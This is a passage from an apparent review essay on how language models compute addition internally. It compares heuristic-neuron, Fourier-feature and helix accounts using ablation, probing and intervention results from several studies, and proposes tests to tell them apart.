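Suppose the possible answers run from 0 to 99. One group of neurons adds 5 to the logit of every answer ending in 2, and another adds 5 to the logit of every answer from 40 to 49. All other logits are zero.

| Groups present | Logit of 42 | Other results ending in 2 | Other results from 40 to 49 | Probability of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 5 | 5 | 89% |
| Range only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 9% |
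| Last digit only | 5 | 5 | 0 | 9% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Removing either group leaves ten results tied for first place because the remaining group raises their logits equally, so neither group contains a copy of the answer. If the groups were copies that each added 5 to the logit of 42 alone, removing one would still leave 42 in first place, with a probability of 60%.

Removing either group alone causes a loss of about 80 points, but removing both causes a loss of only 88, so the damage is subadditive, as with an AND gate.

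Real models lose less per rule, probably because their rules overlap. Adding a third group that favours even results raises the probability of the answer 42 by only 3 points, to 92%. Every result ending in 2 is even, so the last-digit group already contains the third group's information. A bag of heuristics can therefore contain some redundancy even when no two rules are the same.

### Fourier features and the number helix

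Fourier analysis splits any pattern over the numbers into waves. A wave with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, while one with period 100 varies slowly and indicates a number's rough size. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260. The model reached 99.74% accuracy. They converted the output of each attention layer and MLP block into logits for the numbers and found strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLP blocks also produced strong waves with long periods.

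To test whether the model uses these waves, they projected either the long ones or the short ones (periods up to about 10) out of the outputs:

| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model made different kinds of errors depending on which waves were removed. Without long waves in the MLP outputs, it kept the correct last digit but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention outputs, it was off by less than 6. The toy example fails in the same two ways. Every wrong candidate differs from 42 by a multiple of 10 without the range group, and by at most 7 without the last-digit group.

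The split between what attention and MLP blocks compute may be specific to this fine-tuned model. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found last-digit and remainder rules in MLP neurons.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves with a straight line to form a helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

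C is a fitted matrix that places these nine values in the residual stream. In their account, the model adds by rotating, like a clock hand. For 17 + 25 with a period of 10, 17 lies at 252° and 25 at 180°. Their sum, 432°, is the same as 72°, the position of every number ending in 2. With a period of 100, the angles are 61.2° and 90°, and their sum, 151.2°, is the position of 42.

The researchers tested the helix by replacing the residual stream at the first operand's token with the stream from another prompt, or with a fitted approximation of it, and measuring how much the logit of the other prompt's answer rose. In GPT-J, the actual stream raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, the helix by 7.21, and a general-purpose approximation, using as many principal components as the helix has dimensions, by 6.13. The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division (4.55 against 5.24)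 and on multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65).

Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the inputs of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons with periodic functions of a, b and a + b. With the fitted values, the model achieved about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. They could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b. The a + b helix also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

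### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the neurons. Over the results 0 to 99, the rule "ends in 2" is the sum of a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues found four of those five periods. The rule "from 40 to 49" contains none of the five, and about 90% of its variance lies in waves with periods longer than 10. The last-digit group can therefore be the short-period part of a number code, and the range group can be mostly the long-period part.

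The labelling method cannot distinguish a neuron that follows a smooth wave from one that implements a rule. For example, a neuron's activation could rise and fall smoothly with period 10, never drop below zero and peak at results ending in 2, while its output promotes numbers in the same pattern. The prompts at the top of its list would be exactly those whose results end in 2, so it would score a perfect 1 for that rule.

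Later work also suggests that the heuristic labels describe the neurons only loosely. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems in three Llama-3 models. For problems that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons matched the same rule types in all three formats, and the average over the four operators was 30.6%. The repair is consistent with both separate heuristics and a single number code, because the successful run used the same operands and its activations already favoured the right answer.

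A periodic pattern in number embeddings is weak evidence for a usable code. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every model they examined, and even in how often each number appears in the training text. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings because variation within each last-digit class obscured the differences between classes. The ablations and replacements of Zhou and colleagues and of Kantamneni and Tegmark are therefore better evidence for a usable code than their spectra.

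The accounts make different predictions about what later layers read. If neurons only promote particular number tokens, their output should be of little use in a task whose answer isn't a number, whereas a general number code should work whether or not the answer is a number.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this by comparing plain addition with questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They used distributed alignment search to find the subspace that holds the answer in each task. When they moved the subspace's contents from "6 + 8 =" into a months question, the model answered "February", the fourteenth month counting from January. Moving the contents from a months question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high are counted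 as correct. The time-arithmetic head that Quirke tested in Qwen2.5-7B did not transfer this cleanly.

This is strong evidence for a common format, at least for sums in this model. Feucht and colleagues then looked for the layer 18 neurons that write to the addition subspace and found 28, or 0.2% of the layer. Zeroing them cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

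The 28 neurons divide into clusters that fire with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster writes to a plane for its own period, and the clusters' output directions are orthogonal to one another. The match between a neuron's firing period and the plane it writes to is a real finding. All 28 neurons also write to the addition subspace, but this is expected because the researchers selected them by where they write.

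Individual neurons in these clusters still look like heuristics. One period-5 neuron combines a signal that is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 with another that is active when the number of hours added leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This neuron mainly responds to just one of the five combinations of remainders that give a sum with a remainder of 1. In the period-2 cluster, one neuron fires when an even and an odd number give an odd sum. The other fires only when both numbers are even, so it would not help with 17 + 25. The two neurons write in nearly opposite directions.

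This evidence favours a combined account in which neurons apply partial rules and each cluster's total is one part of a number code. It covers a single model and one layer in detail. Steering the sum through the waves also required a scaling factor of 10, which suggests to Feucht and colleagues that these features alone may not override later computation.

The heuristics account remains stronger outside addition, where the helix fits less well. Nikankin and colleagues also found that the important neurons for any two operators overlapped by only 54% on average. A shared code doesn't imply a general method of adding. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that accuracy still collapsed on sums with more digits, even though representations of remainders had improved.

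### The same quantity or successive ones

If layers held copies of the sum, probes should find the same quantity in each of them. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained separate linear probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found an apparent sequence:

| Property | Layer at which it becomes clear |
|---|---|
| Form of the expression (a + b, b + a or a + a) | About 14 |
| Carries | About 19 |
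| Sum within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509 | About 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | After 28 |
| Correct answer as the top prediction | 23 to 31 |

Yan interprets the later digit probes as a further stage of abstraction. However, sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so the sum probe was already reading that digit at layer 19. The later digit probes had the harder task of working for sums of every size. The information may have been present earlier in a format that varied with the size of the sum. Since Yan trained a new probe for each layer, the results can't show whether two layers use the same directions. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also trained its digit probes separately for each layer.

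Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested whether probes trained on one layer work on others. In a small Llama model, they worked well on most other layers, except the first and last. But the probes decoded numbers in the input text, not sums, and the researchers attribute the consistency mainly to the residual stream carrying information forward between layers.

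Interventions give better evidence that the models represent different quantities in succession. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues could change the starting month and the number of months separately just before the layer 18 MLP. After that MLP, their success at changing the starting month fell by about 80 points, but they could fully swap the answer. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLP blocks 14 to 18 mainly turn the operands a and b into a + b, and that blocks 19 to 27 read a + b and promote the answer.

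Within a stage, layers may write different parts of the same number. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers and the one in layer 45 favoured numbers with the correct last digit. GPT-J's blocks 14 to 18 could each write a different part of the sum, or all of it. Fitting a helix to each block's output distinguishes these cases only if the researcher compares the periods and the errors.

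### Tests that would separate the accounts

Joint probing can distinguish copies from the other two arrangements, but it can't distinguish heuristics from parts of one number code, so the table also includes comparisons across operands and tasks.

| Test | Copies of the answer | Separate heuristics | Parts of one code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the groups' output subspaces | Same or different | Depends on the numbers each group promotes | A separate plane for each period |
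| Add the range group to a probe for the sum on the last-digit group | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Compare one group's total write on 17 + 25, 19 + 23 and 40 + 2 | The same | Varies with the operands | The same |
| Replace the last-digit group's write with a mapped version of the range group's | Answer recovers | No recovery | No recovery |
| Replace one group's write with its write from a months question with the same sum | Depends on whether the tasks share a format | Little recovery if the rules are specific to a task | Answer recovers |

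Feucht and colleagues came closest to running the subspace test. Their result is less decisive than it looks because the vectors for number tokens can be periodic. A neuron that just promotes every number ending in 2 could therefore write to the same planes as a neuron that contributes to a number code.

The comparison across operands would be more informative. Feucht and colleagues show that the clusters' writes add up to the right angles for "four hours after 18:00", but the comparison needs many operand pairs with the same sum. Their swaps between tasks moved the whole answer subspace, so the results don't show whether each cluster's write could be exchanged separately. Naganna and colleagues exchanged activations between formats, but always into the same neurons.

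No published study appears to have trained joint probes on groups of arithmetic neurons or replaced one group's output with another's. The 28 neurons in layer 18 would be a practical place to start, since they are few and already sorted by period. Replacing one neuron with a rescaled version of another neuron from its cluster would also show whether any are copies.
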